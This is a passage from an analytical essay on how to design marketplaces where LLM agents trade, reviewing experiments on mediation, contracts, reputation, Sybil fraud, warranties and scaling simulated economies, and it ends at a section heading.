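Under mediation, the agents first voted on the rules for the mediator, a neutral program. Either side of a trade could then hand its part over to the mediator for free. If both did, the mediator swapped the goods and neither could cheat. If only one did, the mediator followed the rule the agents had chosen, which could be to cancel the trade.

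With contracts, one agent proposed terms, the other signed or refused, and an agent that broke a signed contract paid a penalty. The monitor was modelled on the governance graph used against collusion. It warned, fined and eventually suspended agents that kept cheating or hardly traded. Public reputation scores showed agents how others had behaved. Agents that could choose their partners saw these scores too, and could cut links to cheats and ask for links to better traders.

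The last two mechanisms relied on victims to act. In the court, an agent paid 1 to file a complaint. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3. An agent that filed a false complaint paid 2 more. Sanctions let any agent anonymously spend 1 to destroy 3 of another agent's utility.

### Why guaranteed exchange beat punishment

A mediator that cancels every trade in which only one side has delivered removes the outcome in which an honest agent loses 1. An agent that always uses the mediator gains 2 or nothing, so it can safely trade with strangers. The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades. The researchers describe mediation as the only mechanism under which utility increased as cheats arrived. Only mediation produced a rise at every stage, but utility in the market with contracts also finished higher than it started.

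Punishing a cheat adds to the victim's loss. A dairy that has lost 1 to a cheating bakery can spend another 1 to wipe out the bakery's gain of 3. That may deter the bakery from cheating the next agent, but the dairy is now down 2. Each agent would therefore prefer that another agent pay for deterrence, and the researchers blame this free-riding for the poor result of sanctions.

It can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had paid for sanctions, the market should have worked like the one with no mechanism and scored about 1,209, not 685. The gap was also about as large in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived, as at the end. More likely, ordinary agents were punishing one another, or traded less to avoid punishment. Each sanction destroys 4 points in total, and sanctioning an honest agent achieves nothing.

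The court's result is just as puzzling. The researchers suggest that the filing fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from filing, but if agents didn't use the court, utility should also have stayed near 1,209. And an agent with a provable case gained a net 2 by filing, so the fee alone was no reason not to file.

Contracts also failed. The market with contracts had only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with no mechanism. The researchers point to the extra steps and to the penalty, which looks like a risk to an agent that could trade without a contract. An agent that expects its partner to deliver anyway also gains little from a contract. The agents created 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. They broke 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21%.

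The number of trades is a poor measure of how well a market works. Contracts cut the number of trades by 78% but honest agents' utility by only 7%, so either each contract covered more goods than an ordinary trade or the two counts are not comparable. The mediated market also had a third fewer trades than the market with no mechanism, yet its agents earned more.

### How much a single run can show

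The researchers ran each set of rules once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. A later result suggests that this variation may be large. When they replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with versions meant to do more damage, one of these versions raised honest agents' utility by 14%. They suggest that the new cheats acted as extra trading partners, but the increase may also be due to chance.

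Four of the mechanisms (choice of partners, the monitor, contracts and reputation) finished within 12% of the market that had none, so we can't tell from this experiment whether any of them is better than doing nothing. Mediation's 29% lead and the 43% shortfall under sanctions are harder to dismiss.

Even mediation's lead may come partly from its prompt, where agents read that delegating was their strongest tool against cheats, unless the prompts for the other mechanisms included equally strong recommendations. Oddly, mediation was also already 13% ahead in the first 50 rounds, when there were no added cheats to guard against.

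The test was also mild. The market with no mechanism never came close to collapse, and its honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50. With 16 cheats, 17 of an honest agent's 33 possible partners were honest, so $q$ was about 52%. By the formula above, even an agent that picked partners at random would have gained about half a point per trade, which is why the market held up. Ignoring the network, the researchers would have needed more than 34 cheats, with the same number of honest agents, to push $q$ below a third.

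The most damaging attack tested on the mediated market cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%. The paper concludes that mediation is robust because utility stayed positive, but utility also stayed positive under every other mechanism against the simple cheats. The paper's own definition of robustness requires a comparison with an unprotected market under the same attack, which it doesn't report.

### A comparison that favours contracts

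Contracts ranked first in a much larger experiment. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. One of the games has the same structure as the swap of milk for bread. They tried every combination of models three times, which took more than 50,000 decisions. On their scale, 0 means everybody cheats and 1 means everybody cooperates.

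| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 |
| None | 0.07 |

These contracts differ from the ones that failed in the marketplace. Before each game, every player proposes a contract, the players vote, and the winning contract takes effect if the players accept it. It automatically moves points between them depending on what each one does. In the milk and bread example, the contract might take 2 from a player who cheats and give it to the victim. Cheating an honest partner then yields 1 instead of 3, while delivering yields 2 if the partner delivers and 1 if it doesn't. Delivering is therefore the best choice whatever the partner does.

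The traders in the marketplace had to negotiate a contract for each deal, and many broke it and accepted the penalty. The two experiments therefore tested different things under the same name, and their results agree more than their rankings suggest. Contracts seem to work when they are easy to agree on and large enough payments follow automatically. The games and models also differed, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

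Mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to hand their decisions to the mediator. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which owners switch to whichever model earns the most, and the scores for contracts, mediation and repeated play all rose to at least 0.99. Among pricing agents, the same competition for earnings made things worse because the first owner to start undercutting earned more. This competition helps the designer when a mechanism makes cheating unprofitable.

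Reputation did badly, although in theory it can sustain cooperation. Players met a new partner each round and saw a record of recent rounds. They mostly cheated partners who had just cheated, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so good behaviour earned no reward.

Anything that helps agents keep their promises also helps a cartel, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. An enforceable contract could hold five milk shops to an agreed price much better than a written truce does.

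### The market for lemons

A mediator can ensure that a crate of milk changes hands, but it can't easily tell whether the milk is sour. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars, where bad cars are known as lemons, to show what can happen when only the seller knows the quality of the goods.

Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $2,000 to its owner. Buyers can't tell them apart. If half the cars are good, a buyer will pay at most the average value of $7,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000 or less. Every good car could have changed hands at a gain of $2,000, but none does. If $s$ is the share of good cars, they stay on the market only if

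$$10{,}000\,s + 4{,}000\,(1 - s) \ge 8{,}000, \qquad \text{so } s \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Reputation is the usual remedy, since a seller who passes off bad goods as good ones gets bad reviews. It works only if the reviews stay attached to the seller. Someone who runs many accounts can drop one when its reviews turn bad and switch to another. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

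Karten, Crow and Jin tested this in the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar*, the simulation that also contains their price war. The market has 12 sellers and 12 buyers and runs for 50 steps. At each step, a buyer sees up to five listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's reputation, and buys one car or none. Each car's quality is poor, fair, good or mint. After a purchase, the buyer learns the car's true quality and can vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

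One fraudster runs 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 seller accounts. The fraudster's accounts all sell poor cars, worth $5,000 each, as better ones. When an account's reputation falls below 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a free new one that starts at 0.8.

The buyers, which ran on three different frontier models, were hard to fool. With three false accounts, the fraudster took less than 5% of all revenue. With nine, the fraudster took 10% to 17%, although three quarters of the sellers were false. But buyers passed on more of the listings, and bids fell from about ten per step to six. The drop was due partly to the lemons problem and partly to there being only three honest sellers left to buy from.

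The false accounts' reputations settled at 0.4 to 0.5, while honest sellers' were nearly perfect. A buyer could have avoided most fraud by refusing any seller below, say, 0.7, but would still have been exposed to new false accounts, which start above that threshold. The ordinary buyers did not consistently act on this difference in reputation.

The researchers then instructed buyers to be sceptical. They listed the normal price range for each quality, warned that some sellers lie, and told buyers to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six false accounts and Gemini buyers, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30% without much change in trade, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. That is a useful gain from a few sentences of text, but still a poor result for buyers when half the sellers are honest.

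### What training added

The researchers also trained Qwen 3.5 9B, the small model they had used for their pricing agent, as a buyer. Training took seven rounds of 16 markets, each with one trained buyer and 11 ordinary ones. The reward depended on detecting fraud, the value the buyer got for its money and the health of the market. As the buyer improved, the program raised the number of false accounts from three to about seven.

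Detection rose from 88% to 92%, but it moved between 87% and 95% during training, so the gain could be noise. However, the markets got harder during training, so even steady detection would be an improvement. Testing the model before and after training on the same set of markets would show whether it improved.

A buyer can reach a high detection rate by refusing every offer, so it also matters how often the buyer bought from honest sellers. That rate was only 17% to 33%. Some of this may be unavoidable, because a buyer that sees five listings can buy only one. But if every buyer were this cautious, honest sellers might struggle to find customers. As described, the simulation gives honest sellers no way to leave, so it doesn't show whether they would be driven out, which is what makes Akerlof's market collapse.

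### A warranty that the seller pays for in advance

A warranty backed by a deposit can also deter sellers from misdescribing their goods. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which the buyers and sellers were GPT-4o agents. When only reputation restrained them, sellers learned to advertise low-quality goods as high-quality. Deception fell in another version of the market, where sellers could offer a warranty by depositing money that went to the buyer if a check proved the description false.

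How large must the deposit be? If good quality costs the seller $C_H$ to produce, poor quality costs $C_L$, and buyers check a share $r$ of their purchases, lying about a warranted product doesn't pay when the deposit $E$ satisfies

$$r\,E > C_H - C_L.$$

If fresh milk costs a shop 30 cents a carton more than old milk, a deposit of just over 30 cents is enough when every buyer checks, but it has to be over $1.20 when only a quarter do.

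Like mediation, the warranty protects a single trade, regardless of who the seller is or whether it will still exist tomorrow. Reputation is weakest when the seller is unknown or may soon disappear. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback about sellers shortly before they left the site.

Real guarantees may not be as cheap as the simulated ones, however. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median payment of one cent across 66 million payments made by software agents over 157 days. Some services that hold a payment until a third party has checked the work set a minimum of about a dollar. Guaranteeing quality would cost far more than most of these purchases, so agents will probably keep relying on reputation for small trades.

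### Making identities costly to replace

Reputation and sanctions both deter fraud by tying future losses to an identity, so they fail if the owner can get a new identity for free. Suppose a fraudster gains $g$ from each fraud and manages $n$ of them before buyers catch on. Fraud becomes unprofitable only if a replacement identity costs more than $n\,g$. A poor car sold as a good one for $30,000 brings in about $25,000 more than it is worth. If each account can be used for two such sales, a new account would have to cost more than $50,000. In the marketplace with 18 traders, cheats could not return under new names, which probably made reputation, fines and sanctions look more effective than they would be if cheats could.

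False identities are cheap outside simulations. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system in which anyone can register or rate an agent, on three blockchains. By May 2026 it had more than 170,000 registered agents. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated false identities. Removing their ratings left 16% of rated agents on one blockchain, and 78% and 87% on the other two, with no valid ratings. The researchers inferred this coordination from patterns of activity and did not prove fraud, but even a large error would leave the scores nearly useless.

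*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing (2026)* summarises older theory on the limits of reputation systems. John Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, a system cannot rule out false identities without a central authority to vouch for real ones. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when participants can easily change their names, a market has to distrust all newcomers, including the honest ones. Alice Cheng and Friedman proved that participants can use false identities to manipulate any reputation score that treats everyone symmetrically, though some scores calculated from a particular participant's point of view can resist this.

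Anduin is a score of the second kind. A new seller earns a buyer's trust only through customers it shares with sellers the buyer already uses, so fake customers must first spend real money at honest businesses. Ramji and colleagues, who developed Anduin at the payments company Circle, prove that a fake seller's score can never exceed the amount spent this way. In their tests, pushing a fake seller to the top of the list for all 813 buyers cost $8,259, compared with $358 when the score only counted shared customers. For the largest buyer alone, which had spent $12,612 in three months, it cost only $291, so a fraudster who expected to take more than that from the buyer would still profit.

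A buyer can also limit its possible losses. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) caps the total that agents can pay to unknown sellers at the amount of trust that others have extended to them. In the paper's experiments, the possible loss stayed bounded even with 10,000 false identities. But approving a common payment costs 4 to 21 cents, several times the median payment in the Anduin data.

The most direct fix is to tie every agent to one verified person or company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* proposes this so that a marketplace can disregard a hundred endorsements that all come from the same owner. An owner who loses a good reputation then can't buy another, and fines and suspensions apply to the owner instead of an account. The marketplace has to pay for the checks, and owners give up some privacy. A large refundable deposit would avoid identity checks, but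 it would keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it.

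## From a small simulation to a large economy

The price war had five firms, the bubble experiments six forecasters and the taxed banking network 20 banks, while a real marketplace could have millions of agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that two or three agents negotiating prices are too few for cascades or complex market dynamics to appear. That claim is too strong, because the chain of unpaid debts from the shop to the wholesaler and the dairy needed only three. A small simulation can show how a failure starts, but it is much worse at showing how far the failure would spread among more agents, over a longer time, with other models, or with costs that the simulation left out.

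### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose every shop in a town has an agent that forecasts tomorrow's demand for milk, and the wholesaler's stock depends on the average forecast. Let the variance of one agent's error be 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. Each error then has a part that all agents share, with variance $r$, and a private part with variance $1-r$. Averaging over $N$ agents divides the variance of the private part by $N$ but leaves the shared part as it was, so the variance of the average error is

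$$\frac{1-r}{N} + r.$$

| Agents | Independent errors ($r=0$) | Correlated errors ($r=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

The large economy is far steadier than the small one if agents' errors are independent, but with a correlation of only 0.2, 10,000 agents are no steadier than five independent agents. A five-agent test would hardly reveal this problem, because the correlation raises the variance only from 0.20 to 0.36, and a few runs can't reliably distinguish the two. At 10,000 agents, the same correlation makes the variance 2,000 times larger than it would be with independent errors.

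Agents that share a base model probably have correlated errors. A designer can estimate $r$ without simulating a large economy by giving many agents the same series of markets and comparing their mistakes. But $r$ may rise during a bubble, when it matters most. In *Machine Spirits*, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began to follow the trend once the agents around them did.

LLM agents also seem to differ less from each other than people do. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) repeated an experiment in which applicants chose between a standard job and a more flexible one at different rates of pay. As the pay gap changed, people shifted gradually from one job to the other, while LLMs switched abruptly. In a survey about how households would respond to a 10% change in earnings, most of the LLMs matched the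 spread of human answers less well than an even split among the seven options would have.

In a large population, it matters whether workers' switching points vary. If 1,000 workers have switching points spread evenly over a range of $4, a 10-cent change in pay makes about 25 of them switch. If they all have the same switching point, the same change makes either all of them switch or none.

The researchers recommend decision models, a newer type of AI model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. The best of these matched the variety of human answers more closely than LLMs did, ran about ten times faster than the fastest LLM and could cost less than a hundredth as much, which makes them attractive for simulating large numbers of people. But if LLM agents will do the trading, the actual economy will lack variety too, and a simulation that replaces them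 with more varied agents will make it look safer than it is.

Simulations with LLM agents rarely have more than a thousand agents. According to Saxena and colleagues, some have passed a million by using one query to decide for a whole group, or by letting only some agents act at each step. Both shortcuts can change the result. If one answer decides for 20,000 agents, their errors are perfectly correlated, so the errors of a million agents in 50 such groups average out no better than those of 50 agents. If a tenth of the agents act at each step, a sale that would have reached the market at once takes ten steps, which gives buyers time they would not have in reality.

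### Tipping points

Size also matters when a small change in a rule can move an economy from one regime to another. Stanislao Gualdi and colleagues studied such changes in *Tipping points in macroeconomic agent-based models* (2015), using a simplified model called Mark 0. Its firms hire when demand exceeds their output and fire when goods go unsold, and households spend part of their wages and savings. Unemployment stayed low unless firms hired too slowly compared with how fast they fired, in which case the economy collapsed. When the researchers also limited how much debt a firm could carry before going bankrupt, some settings produced recurring crises without any outside shock.

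A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a given day half the shops sell out and could have sold $g$ more cartons, while the other half have $g$ cartons left over. A shop that sold out raises its output by a share $\eta_+$ of the gap, and a shop with leftovers cuts its output by a share $\eta_-$. The average change per shop is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_+ - \eta_-)\,g.$$

If $\eta_+$ is 0.10 and $\eta_-$ is 0.11, average output falls by $0.005g$ a day. This decline can continue when the shops' wages pay for their customers' shopping, because demand falls along with output. If demand came from outside the town, lower output would soon cause shortages and the fall would stop. Raising $\eta_+$ to 0.12 turns the decline into growth. In Mark 0, the exact tipping point also depends on other settings.

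A shop owner might reasonably instruct an agent to cut orders quickly when milk goes unsold and to restore them cautiously afterward. This protects the shop, but if every shop does it, the town may cross the tipping point.

A small simulation could easily miss this decline. If chance decides which shops sell out each day, the average change among five shops has a standard deviation of about $0.047g$, nine times the daily decline. The accumulated decline would take about 88 days to match the accumulated random variation, whereas among 10,000 shops it would stand out on the first day. A designer should therefore vary $\eta_+$ and $\eta_-$ across a range and look for sudden changes, instead of testing a single setting. Mark 0's firms follow fixed formulas, so its tipping point can't be applied directly to LLM agents.

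Agreement among LLM agents can also depend on group size. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues (2024), in *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, repeatedly showed each agent the others' choices between two arbitrary options and let it choose again. If $m$ is the share choosing option A minus the share choosing B, an agent's chance of choosing A was roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\right],$$

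where $\beta$ measures how strongly the majority attracts it. In a large group, a lasting majority must satisfy $m = \tanh(\beta m)$, which has a solution other than zero only if $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta = 1.5$, about 93% of agents end up on one side. At 0.9, the group stays evenly divided.

In the experiments, $\beta$ fell as groups grew, so each model had a critical group size above which the group could not reach consensus. That size rose exponentially with the model's language ability, and for the best models of 2024 it was about ten times the size of a typical informal human group. Today's models probably have higher limits.

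The result suggests that a large market might fail to settle on a common delivery standard that a small one adopts easily, but its traders might also be less likely to join a rush to sell. The result is weak evidence for the second effect, though, because De Marzo's agents had to read a list of individual choices, which gets longer as the group grows. A trader can follow the crowd by reading one price, however many agents are trading.

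Later work further weakens the case for simple extrapolation from group size. Ariel Flint and colleagues, in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that the effect of size was not linear and differed between models. Above a certain size, however, outcomes matched a mathematical approximation for very large groups. If the same is true of markets, a designer may need to simulate only enough agents for the results to settle, rather than a million. Lee and colleagues also cite evidence that populations of LLM agents can develop strong collective biases even when the individual agents have none, so testing agents individually can't rule out such biases.

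### A town economy that stalled without crashing

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 100 LLM agents. Agents can work shifts, buy food and talk to each other, and some own businesses and set their prices and wages. The town has 762 businesses with 3,981 items on their menus. Most of the 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks. The researchers work at Karela Technologies, a company that has released the data but not the simulation.

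Money entered and left the town only through recorded accounts for tourists and the government, and every change in an agent's wealth matched its transactions exactly, so the researchers could trace where extra money went. They describe one test as a twelvefold demand shock, but the figures compare separate runs with few and many tourists rather than a change within one run.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
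|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12.00 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that made a sale | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

Wages rose only slightly with the extra demand, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of menu items, whether there were few tourists or many.

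Regmi and colleagues conclude that higher demand does not lead to higher wages because firms do not pass it on. The town's design may partly explain this. It has 100 agents and 762 businesses, so most businesses have no agent who could raise prices or wages unless some agents own many. The researchers say that the menus were hard to shift by design, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help.

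They also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen days later, these agents still had 96.7% of the money. A separate measure based on their purchases suggested that they had spent about 4% of it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers contrast this with estimates that people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

That comparison is less striking than it looks, because one of the cited human studies measured spending over three months. A household that spends 30% of a windfall evenly over that period spends only about 4% in the first 13 days. People may well spend faster at first, but a two-week run can't show that the agents are unusually reluctant to spend.

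Still, an economy can stagnate without a crash. Menu prices in the town hardly moved, so a designer who watched only for price falls would find nothing wrong. The design problem therefore needs its second condition, a minimum for the gains from trade. In a town like this, that condition should include how much new revenue reaches workers and how quickly money changes hands. Rules against bankruptcy can make stagnation worse, because shops have fewer customers if every agent is saving to build up a reserve.

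### How long a test has to run

The town also looked different in longer runs. The researchers measured wealth persistence, the correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and end of a run, which is 1 if no agent changes rank. Wealth quintiles divide the population into five equal-sized groups from poorest to richest.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Wealth persistence | Agents that changed quintile |
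|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

The wealth ranking seems almost fixed after two weeks. It is clearly less fixed after 26 weeks, although that result comes from a single run. The ranking persisted less in every 12-week run than in any two-week run, so the general trend is more convincing than the exact numbers.

Persistence at 26 weeks was 0.752, higher than the early trend implied. If it had kept falling at the rate of the first two weeks, it would have been $0.964^{13}$, or about 0.62. A designer who extended that trend would therefore have overestimated how much the ranking changed, though assuming that the ranking would stay frozen would also have been wrong.

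A test should also give agents enough time to adapt to a rule. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated workers who chose how many hours to work while an LLM planner set their income tax. When the planner could change taxes every 8 steps, it achieved 62.3% of the best possible social welfare, a weighted total of the workers' wellbeing. With 128 steps between changes it achieved 90.0%, and 256 steps brought no further gain. Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a tax change, so a planner that changed taxes sooner was judging its policy by behaviour that had not settled.

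The runs with short tax years were also shorter overall, at 310 steps compared with 6,000, so some of the improvement may come from giving the planner more time. For the same reason, designers testing a market rule could keep doubling the length of the test until the monthly failure rate stops changing.

### Changing the model

In the town economy, replacing the language model changed more than removing the agents' memory did. Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in nine pairs of otherwise matching runs. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and the share of agents changing quintile rose by 62.4%. Both changes went in the same direction in all nine pairs, which would happen by chance only about once in 256 times. Removing memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, but with only six pairs, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

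Some of the difference between models came from technical failures rather than bad decisions. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b failed at economic actions about twice as often, and the researchers had to change several settings before the model worked reliably. A third model, Mistral-Small, could not complete a run. The cause of a failure matters for predicting what happens after a software fix, though it may not matter much to an owner, since a malformed order can bankrupt a shop just as a bad decision can.

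Better models may help. In the tax simulation, the planner reached 90.0% of the best possible welfare with a small Llama model, 97.84% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 98.20% with GPT-4o. That comparison does not cover mixed populations, and a market that mixes models doesn't just behave like the average of its single-model markets. In *Machine Spirits*, the six-model market formed bubbles in about half its runs, although only two of the six models had formed them when trading only with copies of themselves.

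A designer can't test every mixture of models. With shares in steps of 10%, three models allow 66 possible populations and ten allow 92,378. A more practical set of tests covers the current mixture, the one expected next year, and cases in which a single model takes over most of the market. A new release that many owners adopt in the same week should count as a shock.

### Costs and reactions that the simulation leaves out

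Even a large simulation can mislead if it leaves out the costs its agents would pay in a real market. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) reviewed 80 LLM trading systems whose decisions had been tested on past, simulated or live markets. Only 47 of the studies stated their transaction costs. If an agent gains 0.03% on each daily trade before costs and pays 0.05% per trade, it loses about 5% of its capital over 250 trading days. A simulation that left out the 0.05% would show a gain of about 7.5%.

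Only 48 of the 80 reported checking for survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out the past prices of companies that no longer exist. An agent in such a test never holds shares in a company that goes bankrupt, so the test understates the agent's own risk of bankruptcy.

Tests on past prices also leave out the effect of the agents' own orders. The recorded price never reacts, so such a test gives the same result for one agent as for 10,000 copies of it selling at once.

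Some omissions make a simulated market look less safe than it would otherwise. Leaving new firms out of the price-war simulation, for example, probably made its monopolies last too long. The best way to find out which omissions matter is to add the missing features one at a time and see whether the ranking of the rules changes. A rule that ranks first only when trading costs nothing fails this test.

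### Two tests with more agents

Two studies deliberately increased the number of LLM agents, but neither tested whether a larger economy fails more often. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a labour market in which agents bid for jobs or spent a round training. It increased the number of agents from 8 to 128 and measured the inequality of their earnings with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when one agent earns everything. The last column shows each coefficient divided by the highest value possible with $N$ agents, $(N-1)/N$.

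| Agents | Gini coefficient | Corrected for the number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 128 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The correction, which isn't in the paper, removes the apparent rise between 8 and 32 agents. The rise between 32 and 64 remains, but each figure is an average of only five runs. Chiu and colleagues attribute the growing concentration to larger markets having fewer jobs per agent, yet they also report adding jobs to keep that ratio roughly constant. Having more types of job reduced concentration. With 64 agents, the Gini coefficient was 0.66 with four types and 0.57 with 16.

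The experiment measured concentration and reward, not stability. Agents in this market have no running costs or debts, so they can't go bankrupt however little they earn. Concentration may matter for stability, because the failure of a dominant agent would affect many clients at once, but the experiment did not test what happens when one is removed.

The other test is in *LLM Economist*, which increased the number of workers from 3 to 1,000 and reported only speed. The simulation completed 1.16 steps a second with 3 workers and 0.05 with 1,000. Karten and colleagues call this strong evidence that the framework suits large-scale economic simulation, but it shows only that the program runs with 1,000 workers. The paper reports no economic results for more than 100.

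At the reported speed, a full run of 3,000 steps with 1,000 workers would take about 16 hours on eight graphics processors, so an economic test at that size was feasible. With a million workers, one run on the same hardware would take around 21 months if the program processed no more decisions per second than it did with 1,000.

The paper reports one economic difference between small and larger groups. When workers could vote for the planner, two members of a group of three kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less wellbeing. In a group of 100, the planner changed almost every tax year. This fits the idea that a fixed coalition can dominate a small group, but the groups also had different tax brackets and ways of valuing income, so size may not be the reason.

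### Which quantities to hold fixed

Adding agents to a market always changes something else too, so the designer has to choose what to hold fixed. In the price war, for example, there are five sellers and a discovery limit of 3, so each buyer sees three sellers, or 60% of them. With 1,000 sellers, the designer can keep the limit at 3 or keep the share at 60% by letting each buyer see 600.

Suppose 60% of sellers hold their price and the rest charge less. The sellers who hold their price sell only when a buyer sees no cheaper seller, so their combined share of sales is as follows.

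| Sellers | Each buyer compares 3 | Each buyer compares 60% of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 21% | practically 0% |
| 1,000 | 22% | practically 0% |

If the limit on visible sellers stays at 3, sellers that hold their price do better in the larger market. Assuming demand stays at six orders a day per seller, each of them goes from one sale a day to about 2.2, and the price it needs to cover its costs, ignoring tax, falls from 3 dollars to about 1.93. If the share of visible sellers stays fixed instead, sellers that hold their price get no customers. A designer could therefore conclude from the same five-seller test that the price floor would work in a larger market or that it would fail, depending on whether the number or the share of visible sellers is held fixed.

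The right choice depends on how buyers will shop. People on a website may look at three offers no matter how many exist, but a shopping agent might check every seller. If households use such agents, each purchase could involve comparing more offers even if the number of sellers stays the same.

Debt links raise the same problem. In the ecologists' condition for stability, $\sigma\sqrt{SC} < d$, the product $SC$ is roughly the number of links per agent. Suppose each of 20 agents is linked to five others. If the population grows to 2,000 and each agent still has five links, the condition does not change. If each agent instead stays linked to a quarter of the population, $SC$ grows a hundredfold, and agents must recover ten times as strongly to keep the system stable.

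The market's capacity to absorb sales should usually grow too. In the earlier example of forced sales, three indebted funds caused losses for their lenders while one did not, but in both cases $1 million of selling lowered the price by 0.5%. If that amount had risen to $3 million for the three funds, they would have caused the same 16% fall as one. Adding funds without adding buyers is a useful test of crowding, but it does not test a larger market.

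As the market grows, each agent also needs the same number of chances to act and the same information. If 22 agents share 300 turns in a double auction, 2,200 agents need 30,000. In the labour market, agents could normally bid on only five jobs. At the main experiment's ratio of 16 jobs to ten agents, five bids would cover more than a third of the jobs in a market of eight agents but only about 2% in a market of 128. When Chiu and colleagues revealed past winning prices, winning bids late in the run fell from 71% of the client's budget to 61%.

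Some limits can't grow with the population, so a test should keep them fixed. Lee and colleagues give the example of a turn-taking system that works for a few agents but breaks down when many flood the channel. The town economy limited how many conversations an agent could be in, and over 94% of invitations to talk failed. Agents kept sending them despite getting the same error message thousands of times. Crowding may not fully explain the failures, because almost all attempts to leave a conversation failed too.

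In a useful scaling test, the designer would therefore list every ratio held constant, then double the population several times, say from 25 agents to 50, 100, 200 and 400. At each size, the designer would run the simulation enough times to tell a trend from noise, and record the share of agents that go bankrupt and the size of the largest cascade. If those figures level off, the designer has some reason to expect similar results in a larger market with the same ratios and mix of models. If they are still rising at 400 agents, the test has not found a safe size.

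## Testing and proving that a rule holds

Doubling the number of simulated agents shows whether failures become more common as a market grows. The designer still has to decide how many runs are enough at each size and find out whether real agents will follow a rule that the simulated agents had to follow.

The claim that a rule keeps an economy safe combines two claims: the agents obey the rule, and the economy does not fail while they obey it. If $F$ is the failure and $D$ is the event that at least one agent breaks the rule, then

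$$\Pr(F) \le \Pr(D) + \Pr(F \text{ and not } D).$$

A designer who accepts a 1% risk of failure could allow 0.5% for agents breaking the rule and 0.5% for failures that occur even when they follow it. Counting every breach as a failure overstates the risk, since many breaches do no harm. But simulations often leave out rule-breaking. In Thurner and colleagues' simulated market, for example, funds never exceeded their borrowing cap because the program blocked further lending.

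### Rules in a prompt and rules in the software

A rule in the venue's software holds whatever the model decides, because the software refuses the forbidden order, whereas a rule in a prompt holds only if the model follows it. Fines are weaker than refusal because an agent can break the rule and pay. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for example, the firms incurred nearly five fines a run.

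Their system also keeps a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It stores the log with a digest of the rules, a short code that changes if anybody edits the rules. An auditor can therefore check which rules applied when a firm was fined.

Early research on rules for software agents mostly assumed that the agents would obey them. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this assumption suits a system with one designer, but when each agent has a different designer, following some rules may be irrational. The pricebot that earned more by undercutting its patient rivals is an example.

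### An audit of four trading agents

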